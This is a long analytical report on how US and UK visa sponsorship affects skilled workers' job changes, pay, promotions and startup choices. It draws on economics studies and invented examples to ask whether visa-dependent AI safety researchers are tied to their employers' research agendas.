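She can also work for an American organization without leaving London. A small nonprofit in Berkeley could hire her as a self-employed contractor without a US petition or a UK sponsor license. She would have to pay UK tax and keep records of her earnings for her next extension. Kofi couldn't do the same on his Skilled Worker visa, because he needs a UK sponsor for his main job.

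If Marta does move to the United States and loses her job there, she can return to London and look for work without a sponsor, as long as her British visa is still valid. *Global Talent visa*, a guide from Goldsmiths, University of London, says that time spent abroad doing research counts toward the three years required for settlement. A year at an American laboratory therefore need not delay her settlement, provided her visa doesn't expire and the new settlement rules keep that concession.

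## How much does sponsorship reduce job changes?

Workers on an H-1B change employers almost as often as similar Americans until their employer starts a green card application. After that, their job changes fall, by about a quarter in the most recent estimate. Foreigners with new doctorates are less than half as likely as Americans to join a startup. These findings come from studies of engineers, scientists and other graduates, and nobody appears to have measured the effect separately for AI researchers.

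### Pay when workers can't easily leave

A firm has monopsony power if it can pay or treat staff worse because they can't easily leave. Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labor supply to the firm (e), the percentage by which a firm's workforce would grow if it raised pay by 1 percent. If e is 4, a firm that cuts pay by 1 percent eventually loses about 4 percent of its staff.

Suppose a company pays everyone in the same job alike. To attract one more engineer, it has to pay her wage and also give a small raise to everyone already there. Hiring her therefore costs the wage times (1 + 1/e). The company keeps hiring until that cost equals her marginal product, which is the revenue she adds. Rearranging gives the standard result:

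pay = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

If e is 4, workers earn four-fifths of the value they add, so an engineer who adds $300,000 a year earns $240,000. If e is 2, they earn two-thirds, and she earns $200,000. Wright (2026), in *The Missing Margin*, cites earlier estimates that workers add 15 to 40 percent more value than they are paid. That gap, as a fraction of pay, equals 1/e, so e is usually between 2.5 and 7.

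Sponsorship can lower e by making it more expensive or risky to leave, and a shortage of other employers can lower it too. In *Monopsony power and guest worker programs*, Gibbons, Greenman and colleagues (2019) calculated how concentrated employers were in each occupation and area, using data on the H-1B and two visas for farm and other temporary work. They found that many guest workers worked in moderately or highly concentrated markets and that concentration generally lowered wages.

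The formula is less useful for predicting how a sponsored engineer's pay compares with an American colleague's. An H-1B employer must pay her at least what it pays similar staff, so it may find it easier to promote her slowly than to pay her less for the same job. Some newer studies therefore measure promotions as well as pay.

### When it makes sense to leave

For one person, the decision comes down to a simple rule. She should leave if

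gain from the new job > paperwork cost + (chance of losing status × the loss that would follow)

The gain can include anything she values, such as better research, as long as she can put a rough price on it.

Here are some invented numbers for Asha, the H-1B researcher who wants to leave her company. A new job is worth $60,000 more to her than her present one. The paperwork costs her $5,000 in time and legal advice. Losing her status would cost her $400,000, counting the loss of the new job, lost pay and a forced move abroad.

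| When she leaves | Is there a grace period? | Chance of losing status (invented) | Total expected cost | Should she leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After her new employer files a petition | Yes | 1% | $9,000 | Yes |
| After her new employer files a petition | No | 2% | $13,000 | Yes |
| Before her new employer files a petition | Yes | 10% | $45,000 | Yes |
| Before her new employer files a petition | No | 100% | $405,000 | No |

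The extra 1 percent in the second row is the risk that USCIS refuses the petition after she has moved and she has no time to find another way to stay. The chance in the last row is 100 percent because she would be out of status the day after she resigned.

With these numbers, Asha breaks even when her chance of losing status is about 14 percent. Most people would want a lower risk than that, since the possible loss is nearly seven times the gain.

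Suppose the move would also delay Asha's green card, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid the delay. Leaving after the petition would then cost her $59,000 with a grace period, and she would just about leave. Without a grace period it would cost her $63,000, and she would stay. A small change in the H-1B rules can therefore matter much more to someone who is already waiting for a green card.

### Moves before the green card process

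For H-1B workers who are not yet in the green card process, the data on job changes don't support the description "indentured servants", which critics often use for H-1B holders.

Depew, Norlander and Sørensen (2017), in *Inter-firm mobility and return migration patterns of skilled guest workers*, used employee records from six large Indian IT firms operating in the United States. Outside the Great Recession, these firms' guest workers often moved to other American employers. Lower-paid workers were more likely to move than higher-paid ones, as happens when workers have a real choice of employer. When unemployment was high, guest workers tended to leave the country instead.

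Wright cites this study as evidence that visas significantly reduce job switching, but the study's summary emphasizes how mobile the workers were. Because the study relies on company records, it can't measure how often the same people would have moved if they had been citizens. IT service firms are also very different workplaces from AI laboratories.

Hunt and Xie (2019) found in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* that temporary visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as natives with similar characteristics. Their data came from the National Survey of College Graduates, a large federal survey.

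The visa could reduce job changes even if temporary workers and natives move at equal rates, because immigrants might move more than natives if nothing held them back. Wang (2017), in *Permanent Residency and the Job Mobility of High-Skilled Immigrants*, found signs of this in the same survey. Temporary workers were slightly less mobile than comparable natives, but immigrants who had become permanent residents or citizens were more mobile than natives and stayed that way. Wang suggests that some of them had accepted low starting pay or had trouble getting promoted, so they had more to gain from moving. Temporary workers therefore look more restricted when compared with these immigrants than when compared with natives.

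### What happens when the employer files

Hunt and Xie also found that job changes jump when temporary workers become permanent residents. They used the size of the jump to infer how many moves workers had put off during the application. Wright reports their estimate as a reduction of about 20 percent. Wang found that the rate of job changes rose by 66 percent immediately after permanent residence. The published version of that research, *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings* (Wang 2021), attributes the jump mainly to voluntary moves that workers had held back while their employer was sponsoring them.

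A 66 percent jump in the rate of job changes may include moves that sponsorship delayed rather than prevented. Jonas, Asha's German-born coworker, might want to leave in 2027 but wait until his green card arrives in 2028. He would make the same number of moves over his career, but he would spend a year in a job he wanted to leave. If many people do this, the rate rises temporarily as they all make their delayed moves at once.

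Wright studied the start of the green card process rather than the end. He matched the LinkedIn career histories of about 5 million US workers, covering 2005 to 2023, with government records to identify people who probably held an H-1B. He compared these people's moves in the four and a half years before their employer filed for PERM, the first step toward most employer-sponsored green cards, with their moves in roughly the two years after. For comparison, he assigned American workers in the same occupations and cities an imaginary filing date at a similar career stage. The table shows the average number of moves per worker per year.

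| Workers | To another employer, before filing | To another employer, after filing | Within the company, before filing | Within the company, after filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B, from India | 0.338 | 0.244 | 0.074 | 0.031 |
| H-1B, from other countries except China | 0.339 | 0.247 | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| American | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.058 | 0.057 |

Indian workers' moves to other employers fell by 27 or 28 percent on these figures, though Wright's text gives 24 percent. Americans' moves hardly changed. Sponsorship slows departures, but at the lower rate about 39 in 100 Indian workers would still change employers within two years, compared with 49 in 100 at the earlier rate.

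There are several reasons to be cautious about Wright's findings. Only 8 or 9 percent of the H-1B workers he identified had usable records from both periods, and he excluded anyone with fewer than three jobs, which makes the whole group look more mobile than it is. He also inferred each person's origin from jobs held before coming to America, so someone who came straight from an Indian university to an American doctorate, as many AI researchers do, would be hard to place.

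The timing of the filing is a bigger problem. Employers typically file one to three years after hiring an H-1B worker, so the years before a filing often include a job change and the years after often don't, for reasons unrelated to the law. Employers may also file mostly for people who have already decided to stay. The imaginary filing dates for Americans don't correct for this, because nobody chose them. Wright replies that H-1B workers' job changes were rising before the filing and then fell abruptly, which rules out a gradual slowdown. But the same pattern would appear if people joined a company they liked and then asked it to sponsor them.

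Gupta (2022), in *Labor Mobility, Entrepreneurship, & Firm Monopsony*, avoids the problem by using a change that neither workers nor employers chose. Until October 2005, Indian and Chinese workers could submit their final green card application as soon as the earlier steps were done, and then move to a similar job after 180 days. The government had failed to apply the country limits at that stage because its computer systems couldn't count the applications. When it fixed the systems, Indian and Chinese workers had to wait five to seven years before they could submit the final application, compared with about a year for other nationalities. The total time to a green card stayed the same, so the change mainly took away the right to move while waiting.

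Gupta tracked 130,090 immigrants on LinkedIn, about half of them from India or China. After October 2005, Indian and Chinese workers' moves between employers fell by 8 percent relative to other immigrants' moves. Since about 14 percent of the whole group changed employers in a typical year, this is roughly one fewer move per 100 workers each year.

Gupta's 8 percent is probably too low for people actually in the queue. He had to guess from profiles who was applying for a green card, and anyone he wrongly included would lower his estimate. The comparison group also faced a short wait. Wright's 27 percent may be too high for the reasons above. Hunt and Xie's 20 percent lies between them, and a figure near that seems the most reasonable estimate for a worker whose application is under way.

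### The visa or the queue?

The green card queue explains most of the apparent conflict between these studies. Depew and his colleagues, and Hunt and Xie, studied temporary workers as a group. The first study found plenty of movement, and the second found that these workers move about as often as natives. The studies that find workers held back look at the green card application. When the rules of the queue changed in 2005, job changes fell among the nationalities most affected.

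The H-1B has some effect of its own. Wright found that before the filing, and after adjusting for calendar year, H-1B workers made 0.26 to 0.28 moves to other employers per year, roughly a tenth fewer than Americans, who made 0.30 to 0.31. Part of the gap may come from the trouble and risk of a new petition, and part from differences between the two groups of workers.

Job changes fell by almost the same percentage for Indians, who face a long queue, as for workers from countries with short waits. At least three years after filing, Indians were making about 0.21 moves a year and the others about 0.23. Most workers in the second group should by then have been free to take a similar job elsewhere, yet they were still moving less than Americans. Wright suggests that the people who do move drop out of the data, which leaves the ones who stay. Many people in their thirties with a good job and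 a new green card may also not want to move.

Wright also reports that moves to other employers rose again soon after the filing, and attributes this to the right to transfer a final application. That can't be the main reason for Indians, because the rise came within about a year and they normally wait many years to submit a final application. A likelier reason is that USCIS had approved the employer's immigrant petition, which lets a worker keep her place in line when she leaves. If so, the early stages restrict workers most, and Asha would be more restricted during the 16 months her PERM is pending than in the long wait that follows.

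All these studies may understate the harm caused by the queue because they follow people who stayed in the country. *Green Card Quotas and the Misallocation of Talent* (Diethorn, 2023) cites a 2020 finding by Kahn and MacGarvie that each extra year of expected delay made Chinese doctorate holders 2.1 percentage points less likely to remain in the United States.

### Pay and promotions

Estimates of how much workers lose in pay vary widely. *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow, 2011) used a 2003 survey of new immigrants to compare pay changes among people matched by background. It estimated that getting a green card raised pay by about $11,860 a year for workers with an employer sponsor. Mukhopadhyay said in the University of Nevada, Reno's *What is the value of a green card?* that employers had such workers "over a barrel" because asking for a raise or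 leaving could endanger the application.

That survey covered people who had recently become permanent residents, so it left out those who gave up before getting a green card. Matching also can't rule out that people get green cards at about the time they would have earned a raise anyway. Wang followed individuals over time and found a smaller effect: being locked into a job reduced men's earnings by 4.7 percent. Employers gained about 2 percent after subtracting the extra cost of hiring a foreigner.

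*The Labor Market Return to Permanent Residency* (Kroft, Norwich and colleagues, 2026) uses better data, though from Canada: government records for 2004 to 2014 that link workers, employers and visas. The records cover about 200,000 temporary workers whose visas tied them to one employer, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago. The paper compares workers of the same skill level who took equally long to become permanent residents but arrived in different years. Within three years of gaining permanent residence, workers' probability of changing jobs rose by 21.7 percentage points and their earnings rose by 5.7 percent. More than half of the earnings gain came from moving to firms that pay everyone better.

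After workers gained permanent residence, earnings rose by 12 percent for the low-skilled but by only 1.6 percent for the high-skilled. Earnings fell by 4.1 percent for workers from the United States, Britain and other rich countries. Perhaps some of them used their new freedom to choose a job they liked better, though the summary contains no explanation.

The effects on promotion look larger than those on pay. Gupta found that promotions of Indian and Chinese workers fell by 13 percent after October 2005, compared with other immigrants. In Wright's data, moves within the company fell by about 58 percent after the PERM filing. Both economists argue that a company promotes people partly to keep them, so it has less reason to promote someone who can't leave. Gupta mentions a Google policy of answering outside offers within 24 hours, sometimes with a promotion, which doesn't help workers who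 get no outside offers.

Promotions may also fall for a legal reason that involves no calculation by the employer. New duties can force the company to restart PERM, so a manager who wants to help an engineer get her green card may delay her promotion until it is safe. Wright assumes that immigration rules don't directly affect moves within a company, which is wrong at this stage. His model can match the fall in promotions only if workers produce at least 75 percent more than they earn, far above the usual range of 15 to 40 percent. This suggests that the legal explanation accounts for part of the fall.

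Gupta found that companies with more Indian and Chinese staff gained stock market value in the ten days after the October 2005 announcement, by $28.7 billion altogether. That comes to $104,000 per Indian or Chinese employee, or about 15 percent of a year's wage for each extra year in the queue. The 15 percent is hard to reconcile with Wang's 2 percent. Investors may have overreacted, or they may have valued the lower cost of replacing staff, which wages don't reflect.

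### Startups

Sponsorship seems to affect which employers people choose more than how often they move. *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups* (Roach and Skrentny, 2019) surveyed doctoral students in science and engineering at American universities and followed them into their first jobs. Of the 2,324 who went into industrial research, 15.8 percent of the Americans and 6.8 percent of the foreigners joined a startup, according to Physics World's *Visa policies may restrict access to talent for US tech start-ups*.

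While they were studying, the foreign students were more interested in startups than the Americans were. They were just as likely to apply to startups and receive offers, but they turned the offers down more often. Roach and Skrentny suspect that the students doubted whether a small company could get them a visa, or worried about what would happen if it failed. Diethorn reports that in follow-up surveys, foreigners who had started at established companies and changed jobs after getting a green card were more likely to go to a startup than to another established company.

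Still, Roach and Skrentny asked people about their interests and then tracked what they did, so their study can't separate the effect of the visa from other differences between the groups. A foreign graduate may prefer a safer employer because they have relatives to support or less money saved. The gap was also much smaller among physicists, with 15.2 percent of Americans and 10.9 percent of foreign graduates joining startups.

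Diethorn used the October 2005 change and a nationally representative federal survey of people with American doctorates to test the effect of green card delays. He compared people who graduated between 2001 and 2010 and faced the new delays to others who didn't. Among those working in American industry, the delays reduced the share who worked at a startup in their first ten years by 7.2 percentage points, or 42 percent. He attributes this to startups being more likely to close before the green card arrives, which at the time meant restarting the application with another employer.

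The whole effect came from Chinese graduates, whose rate fell by 48 percent. Indian graduates faced longer delays but didn't appear to avoid startups. Diethorn plausibly suggests that they responded in other ways, by qualifying for the EB-1 category for the most distinguished researchers or by moving to Canada, but the pattern still weakens the case that longer delays keep people out of startups. Kahn and MacGarvie had found no significant effect on work at small startups.

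Gupta supports Diethorn's conclusion with different data. In his LinkedIn sample, Indian and Chinese workers' moves to startups fell by 15 to 20 percent after October 2005, while their moves to established firms fell by 5 to 7 percent. His cutoffs for a startup were ten years of age and 200 employees, and most AI safety organizations would also fall within them.

Gupta also estimates that the change led to 12,000 fewer new firms from 2006 to 2010, or 1.2 percent of the total. He argues that this was because founders couldn't hire the people they needed, since the change didn't affect when immigrants got their green cards and could freely found companies. His best evidence is that Americans with many Indian and Chinese colleagues also founded fewer firms. But the change also delayed the work permit that comes with a final green card application, which immigrants could have used to work for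 their own companies, so some of the people it kept from founding firms were probably immigrants.

Early visa restrictions may have lasting effects. Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues found that visa rules push graduates into narrow professional roles and can make them less likely to start companies later, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Finds Visa Policies Stifle Immigrant Entrepreneurship*. A researcher may have spent ten years learning to work in a large organization by the time she has a green card.

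### Reforms that loosened the tie

Governments have occasionally made it easier for sponsored workers to leave their employers, which gives economists another way to measure the effect. The largest estimate comes from Naidu, Nyarko and Wang's study of a reform in the United Arab Emirates that relaxed the restrictions on migrants changing employers. According to Wright, they found that before the reform, firms paid their existing migrant workers only about 51 percent of their marginal product, which means e in the formula was about 1.

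The result shows how much employers can gain when the law largely prevents workers from leaving. It is a poor guide to Asha's pay, because she can move to any employer that petitions for her without her company's consent.

The Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992, which unexpectedly gave green cards to Chinese students in the United States, is closer to the situation of AI researchers. Lan's *The Effects of Green Cards on the Wages and Innovations* studied those who were finishing doctorates. Many skipped the usual temporary research post at a university and went straight into companies or government. Four to eight years after graduating, they earned 9 percent more than a comparison group. Much of that gain probably came from choosing a different kind of first job rather than from bargaining harder or moving more often. This suggests that immigration rules had been keeping some people in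 university research who would have preferred to leave.

In the summer of 2007 the US government let green card applicants from every country submit their final applications, then reversed itself the next month. Mo Shen's *Skilled Labor Mobility and Firm Value* uses this and other errors in the government's estimates of available green cards to study the effects of limits on changing employers. When the limits loosened, skilled workers' wages rose and the value of the firms that employed them fell. This is the mirror image of Gupta's result for 2005, which makes it less likely that either result was a coincidence.

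No country in these studies has let all its temporary workers change employers freely, so Kroft and colleagues simulated that policy for Canada. In their model, temporary workers' wages rise sharply because they can look for better jobs while employed. Wages fall for Canadians, mostly the low-paid, who face more competition. Firms' profits hardly change, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. The simulation covers all skill levels, and the policy would probably affect wages much less for scientists, whose pay rose very little when they became permanent residents.

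### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

AI researchers earn far more than the people in these studies. The median salary on the green card filings in Wright's sample was $93,000, while the median in OpenAI's H-1B filings is $285,000. Only about a quarter of the H-1B workers Wright studied were in computing or mathematics.

High pay by itself doesn't make it easier to leave. If Asha earned twice as much, the gain from a better job might double to $120,000, but the loss from having to leave the country would also double, to $800,000. She would still break even at about a 14 percent chance of losing status, and only the paperwork would matter less. Wright found that moves within the company fell after the filing at every wage level, and among people with and without advanced degrees, so the queue seems to affect well-paid workers too.

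Strong demand and good lawyers help more, because they reduce the chance of losing status. A researcher with three offers can easily wait until one company has filed its petition, and a large AI company can restart her PERM application soon after she arrives. Sponsorship probably reduces moves between large AI companies by less than the roughly 20 percent that seems typical.

How much sponsorship reduces job changes depends on companies competing for staff, which they haven't always done. Gupta notes that Apple, Google, Intel and several other companies faced allegations in 2013 that they had agreed not to recruit each other's employees.

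The findings may not apply to the most distinguished researchers, who can use the EB-1 category. Gupta left EB-1 out of his study because the restrictions didn't apply to it at the time.

The findings on startups apply better to AI researchers, because they cover people who have the same training as many AI researchers and were already in strong demand. The foreign graduates in Roach and Skrentny's survey had offers from startups and still chose large companies. A small AI safety group has most of the features that may have put them off, such as uncertain funding and little experience with visa petitions. It also can't offer shares that might become very valuable, so the main reason to accept the risk is the work itself.

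Most of the data, however, predate January 2017, when the grace period and the protection of priority dates took effect. Both protections probably made startups and small nonprofits less risky than they were for the graduates Diethorn studied. If the proposal to abolish the grace period is adopted, the older data may become a better guide to how researchers behave.

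## Are visa-dependent safety staff pressed to stay with an organization's agenda?

Some visa-dependent safety staff probably are pressed to stay with their organization's agenda. The pressure is likely to be greatest on junior staff at small nonprofits with a single research agenda. Senior researchers at large labs should feel it much less, because they can change teams or join a rival. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from job advertisements, forum posts, a few public resignations and surveys of postdocs. Postdocs often hold similar visas but do a rather different job.

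A research agenda is an organization's chosen set of problems and methods. One AI safety group might work on interpretability, which is the study of a language model's internal workings to find out what it is computing. Another might test models for dangerous abilities. Safety researchers disagree strongly about which agendas will matter, so it is a problem if some of them work on one only because their visas make it hard to leave their employer.

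The argument that visas cause this runs as follows.

1. Leaving costs a sponsored researcher more than it costs a colleague who is a citizen.
2. Few organizations with a different agenda can sponsor her, and small or new ones are the least able to.
3. Independent work on a grant is often closed to her.
4. So some sponsored researchers who doubt their organization's agenda stay and keep working on it.

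There is good evidence that visa dependence makes it harder to leave an employer, since job changes fall by roughly a fifth once an employer starts a green card application. It is harder to test whether this presses safety staff to stay with their organization's agenda.

### Leaving an employer and leaving an agenda

A visa directly affects only whether a researcher stays with her employer, not whether she stays with its agenda or comes to believe in it. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to continue the same research, on adversarial machine learning, at Anthropic. A researcher can also change her agenda without leaving her employer, for example by transferring from an interpretability team to a testing team.

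People also leave because of a lab's priorities. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and criticized OpenAI for favoring "shiny products" over safety, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Shunyu Yao, a physicist who had been at Anthropic for almost a year, resigned on September 19, 2025, and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China, including its description of the country as an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description too, but saw no way to stay. Most of his other reasons involved internal information he couldn't disclose.

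Yao's move is weak evidence about safety staff. On his website, he describes his research at Anthropic as mostly about improving models' capabilities, and his public objection was political. He doesn't mention his immigration status, so the speed of his move is not evidence of how fast a sponsored researcher could do the same.

He also said that Anthropic was his only job in AI and that he didn't want a single lab to bias what he knew, especially now that labs no longer publish their core research. Someone who spends five years at a secretive lab sees its methods succeed and learns little about the alternatives. She may come to believe in its agenda because the results are good, because she has nothing to compare them with, or because it is unpleasant to think she is wasting her time, and it would be hard for her to tell which.

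All these accounts come from people who left. Someone who stays because of a visa has little reason to announce it.

### Who else can sponsor her?

Established safety nonprofits sponsor visas more readily than the argument suggests. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models threaten humanity, wrote in a job advertisement for an infrastructure engineer that it could "likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa". The salary started at $285,548, almost exactly the median in OpenAI's H-1B filings, although the job required eight years' experience and a nonprofit has no shares to offer.

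Small organizations can also sponsor visas. *Redwood Research*, a page on the job board of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists visa sponsorship at a safety group with at most ten employees. Jobright's *Research Scientist jobs in United States*, a less reliable source, reports that the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI has sponsored H-1B workers.

But these groups are several years old and do technical work. An organization founded last month may have no immigration lawyer, and USCIS may question its first claim to be cap-exempt. The kind of job matters too. METR thought it was unlikely to sponsor people for non-technical jobs, and expected to consider it only for exceptional candidates. A researcher who has decided that regulation is more urgent than experiments may therefore find it harder to get a sponsor than one who wants to run different experiments.

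Hiring practices can add a small obstacle. METR's *Careers* describes an in-person trial of about two days, which METR pays for "subject to visa and other restrictions". Asha, the H-1B researcher who wants to leave her AI company, couldn't accept that pay without a new petition, because her status covers only her current job. Losing two days' pay would hardly deter her, but an older METR advertisement described a trial of one to four weeks as ideal, and a trial that long would be a real problem for someone who can't resign first.

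The large labs can sponsor almost anyone they want, and they recruit heavily from one another. According to Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent, Anthropic hired 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, Meta hired 21 percent and OpenAI hired 14 percent (Fortune, 2026). The figures don't separate out safety staff or sponsored workers.

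Moving to a rival lab can resolve only some of the doubts a researcher may have about her employer's agenda. If she thinks her lab's interpretability work is poor, another lab may do it better or offer her different work. If she thinks nobody should be building more powerful models yet, moving to another company that builds them won't help, and the organizations that agree with her are mostly nonprofits. Visa sponsorship tends to be easiest to get from employers similar to the one she wants to leave.

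### Working on a grant

The argument is strongest for independent research, because a grant provides money but no immigration status. In *Dragon God's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dragon God described finishing a master's degree in theoretical computer science in Britain and wanting to spend a year or two on independent research. Visa limits made that plan barely viable. The writer feared having to spend years in software engineering just to get a sponsor, so the rules could have pushed the writer out of safety research altogether.

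One person who replied once could not quit a job without another lined up, because they would have had to leave the country within two weeks. Their friends who were citizens took sabbaticals lasting months.

The Canadian alignment researcher in *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US* had first asked on LessWrong, where the only reply was a private message suggesting universities. The researcher was happy to stay in Canada and work remotely with collaborators. Working from Canada avoids the need for US sponsorship, but a researcher who already lives in San Francisco would have to give up her home to do it.

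Training programs offer a partial way around the problem. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, supports J-1 (exchange visitor) visas for people who come to Berkeley. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows get $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing. In its advertisement for the autumn 2026 program, MATS said over 80 percent of fellows get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month.

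A fellowship lets a junior researcher try a new agenda, within limits. Each MATS stream has its own research agenda and mentors, and fellows choose among the streams that accept them. Fellows who need a J-1 visa can't take part in Berkeley part-time, so they can't test an idea while keeping another job. MATS can often offer a place in its London office to someone who can't get to Berkeley, but it provides no visa support there. Some J-1 holders must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, so a three-month fellowship could seriously set back someone who already has an H-1B.

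Many US agencies also restrict grants for university research to citizens and permanent residents, as *The ineligibility barrier for international researchers in US academia* (Elias, Sompiyachoke and colleagues, 2024) points out. The Institute for Progress's *High-Skilled Immigration* criticizes the same restriction on federal fellowships for young scientists, and notes that temporary visa holders made up 55 percent of postdocs at federally funded research centers in 2023.

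Private fellowships can be restrictive too. MIT's *Visa Questions* (2025) says its Tayebati Postdoctoral Fellowship doesn't sponsor visas. A foreigner with an American doctorate can hold it on post-study work permission, but Asha couldn't on an H-1B.

### Other reasons to stay, and other ways out

Large labs usually have several safety agendas and let some staff move between them. This is probably the best objection to the argument that visa dependence ties researchers to an agenda, since a researcher who changes teams can abandon an agenda without affecting her immigration status. The objection is weaker while her employer is waiting for PERM certification, because a big change in duties could force the company to restart the process. Changing teams also doesn't help a researcher whose doubts are about the company itself.

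Strong researchers may also qualify for an O-1A or petition for their own green card. These routes make it easier to leave an employer but don't remove every risk. Zifan Wang, a research scientist at Meta, said he could not get a new O-1 visa stamp after visiting family in China, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Researcher Denied U.S. Reentry on O‑1 Visa, Relocates to London*. He planned to continue his AI and AI safety work from London.

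The need for a sponsor is often temporary. In an older study reported by Inside Higher Ed, just over three-quarters of PhDs who had started industry jobs on an H-1B had become permanent residents or had an employer sponsoring them for permanent residency. This is only partly reassuring, because workers change jobs less often during the green card application.

Citizens also stay in jobs they have doubts about. They may be waiting for shares to vest, or they may believe in the mission but dislike their current project. A sponsored researcher who doubts her lab's agenda and stays is evidence of visa pressure only if a citizen with the same doubts, pay and prospects would have left.

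Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 sponsored researchers work at large labs and 20 of them doubt their lab's agenda. If they all had green cards, seven of the 20 would leave within a year for rival labs or established nonprofits, and three would leave for grant-funded work or organizations of their own. Suppose sponsorship stops one of the seven and two of the three, so three people stay because of it. If one of them changes teams, sponsorship has kept two people working on an agenda they doubt.

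Two in 100 is a small effect on the labs, but independent and new projects have lost two of their three recruits. If the real numbers are similar, visas have little effect on how many people work on established agendas but greatly affect how many new agendas get started.

### Two researchers with doubts

Nadia is 26 and works at a ten-person nonprofit in Berkeley that does only interpretability research. It hired her on an H-1B outside the annual cap and pays her $120,000. Viktor is 40 and leads an interpretability project at a large AI company. USCIS has already counted his H-1B against the cap, he has written several well-known papers, and $500,000 of his company shares will vest over the next year. Neither was born in India or China.

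In January 2027 both conclude that interpretability is a dead end. They want to test models for dangerous abilities instead.

| Option | Nadia | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Change agenda without leaving | There is no other team to join | Likely, if the testing team has room |
| Join another large lab | She must win a place in the March lottery and wait until October | He can start once the lab files a petition |
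| Join a nonprofit that tests models | She can start once a cap-exempt nonprofit files a petition | He can start once any nonprofit files a petition |
| Spend a year on a grant | She needs a host to employ her | He needs one too, until he has a work permit or green card of his own |
| Petition for a green card without an employer | Her case is weak for now | His case is strong, and EB-1 currently has no wait |

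Nadia's best option is METR or a group like it. If none is hiring, she has to stay, try the lottery or leave the country. An American in her position could live on savings for six months, run her own tests and use the results to get a job. Junior people often change fields this way, but Nadia can't do it in the United States without finding a sponsor first.

Viktor's main reason to stay is his shares, which would give an American just as strong a reason. He can probably work on testing without leaving the company. Being born in India would lengthen his wait for a green card by years, but it wouldn't stop him from changing teams or labs.

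Much of the difference between Nadia and Viktor comes from their employers. If Nadia had a junior job at Viktor's company, on an H-1B counted against the cap, she could ask for a transfer or move to a rival as soon as the rival filed a petition. If Viktor worked at her nonprofit, he would have to leave it to change his agenda, but his record would give him several ways to leave.

### What happens to postdocs

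Postdocs are the closest group to visa-dependent safety staff that researchers have studied in detail. They are junior scientists, many need a visa, and each usually works for one supervisor with a research agenda. The National Academies' *The Postdoctoral Experience Revisited* (2014) warned that visa restrictions can make foreign postdocs more vulnerable to their supervisors, because losing the job may mean leaving the country. It added that the prospect alone may make them less willing to raise ordinary workplace issues.

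*U.S. Visa Bureaucracy and Its Burdens Among Early Career Scholars* surveyed more than 700 foreign postdocs at Harvard Medical School and its affiliates. Three-quarters reported mental health challenges related to visa stress, and they often described feeling trapped at work. Over 40 percent had spent more than a month in their home country renewing a visa. But someone who feels trapped in a job may still think the research is excellent, and the survey had no American comparison group for visa stress.

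*Does US Science under-invest in International Post-Doctoral Scholars?*, a preliminary paper by Kahn and MacGarvie (2021), comes closer to measuring independence. It compares temporary residents with citizens and green card holders, using a federal survey of more than 3,600 postdocs in 2015 and 2017.

| Measure | Citizens and green card holders with US doctorates | Temporary residents with US doctorates | Temporary residents with foreign doctorates |
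|---|---|---|---|
| Met supervisor at least weekly | 56% | 68% | 73% |
| Had led or co-led a grant proposal | 49% | 34% | 35% |
| Work plan reflects own career goals (1 to 3) | 2.58 | 2.46 | 2.51 |
| Supervisor encourages independence (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 4.30 | 4.22 |

Temporary residents had closer supervision and led fewer grant proposals, but were about as likely to report that their supervisor encouraged independence. They were also less likely to have chosen the job for the chance to do independent research, so their preferences may explain some of the difference in supervision and grant proposals.

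When Kahn and MacGarvie adjust for field, experience, race, language and other differences, the gap in grant proposals falls from about 15 percentage points to 11 for J-1 holders and 6 for other temporary residents. The 6-point gap could be due to chance. Most of the differences in supervision also shrink.

However, adjusting for race may remove part of the effect of holding a temporary visa. Among temporary residents, non-white postdocs had closer supervision and fewer grants, but race made no significant difference among citizens and green card holders. The paper also treats every J-1 holder as having to go home for two years, although the rule applies only to some.

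*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examines the effects of interruptions to laboratories' grants. After an interruption, US-born staff were 3.5 percentage points less likely to still work at the same university. Foreign-born staff were an estimated 1.8 points more likely to, which suggests that they were less able to leave. According to the study, visas aren't necessarily the reason. It also groups people by birthplace, so its foreign-born group can include US citizens.

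None of these studies examined whether postdocs would rather work on a different topic. A postdoc's salary often comes from a grant her supervisor won for a specific project, so even an American may have little choice of topic. Salaried AI researchers usually earn far more, have more employers competing for them and don't depend on one professor's reference. The comparison fits Nadia reasonably well and Viktor hardly at all. It supports the claim that visa-dependent researchers have less independence, but not the claim that they spend years on agendas they doubt.

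### What employers and funders can do

A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that hosts a project, receives its grants and can employ its staff. This can help researchers whose project is too small to petition for their visas. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, has hosted several small AI safety groups this way, though hosting a group doesn't necessarily mean sponsoring its staff for visas.

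If the charity is the researcher's legal employer, it can file the petition. It could also let her move to another of its projects if she lost faith in her current agenda. She would keep the same sponsor, and often wouldn't need a new petition if her duties and workplace stayed similar. This would give Nadia something like the internal transfer that Viktor already has.

The charity has to be a real employer that pays the required wage and takes responsibility for the researcher's work. To avoid the H-1B lottery, it also has to qualify for the cap exemption itself, and a charity that mainly handles administration might not. The researcher would still depend on a sponsor, and her visa status would be at risk if the charity closed its hosting program.

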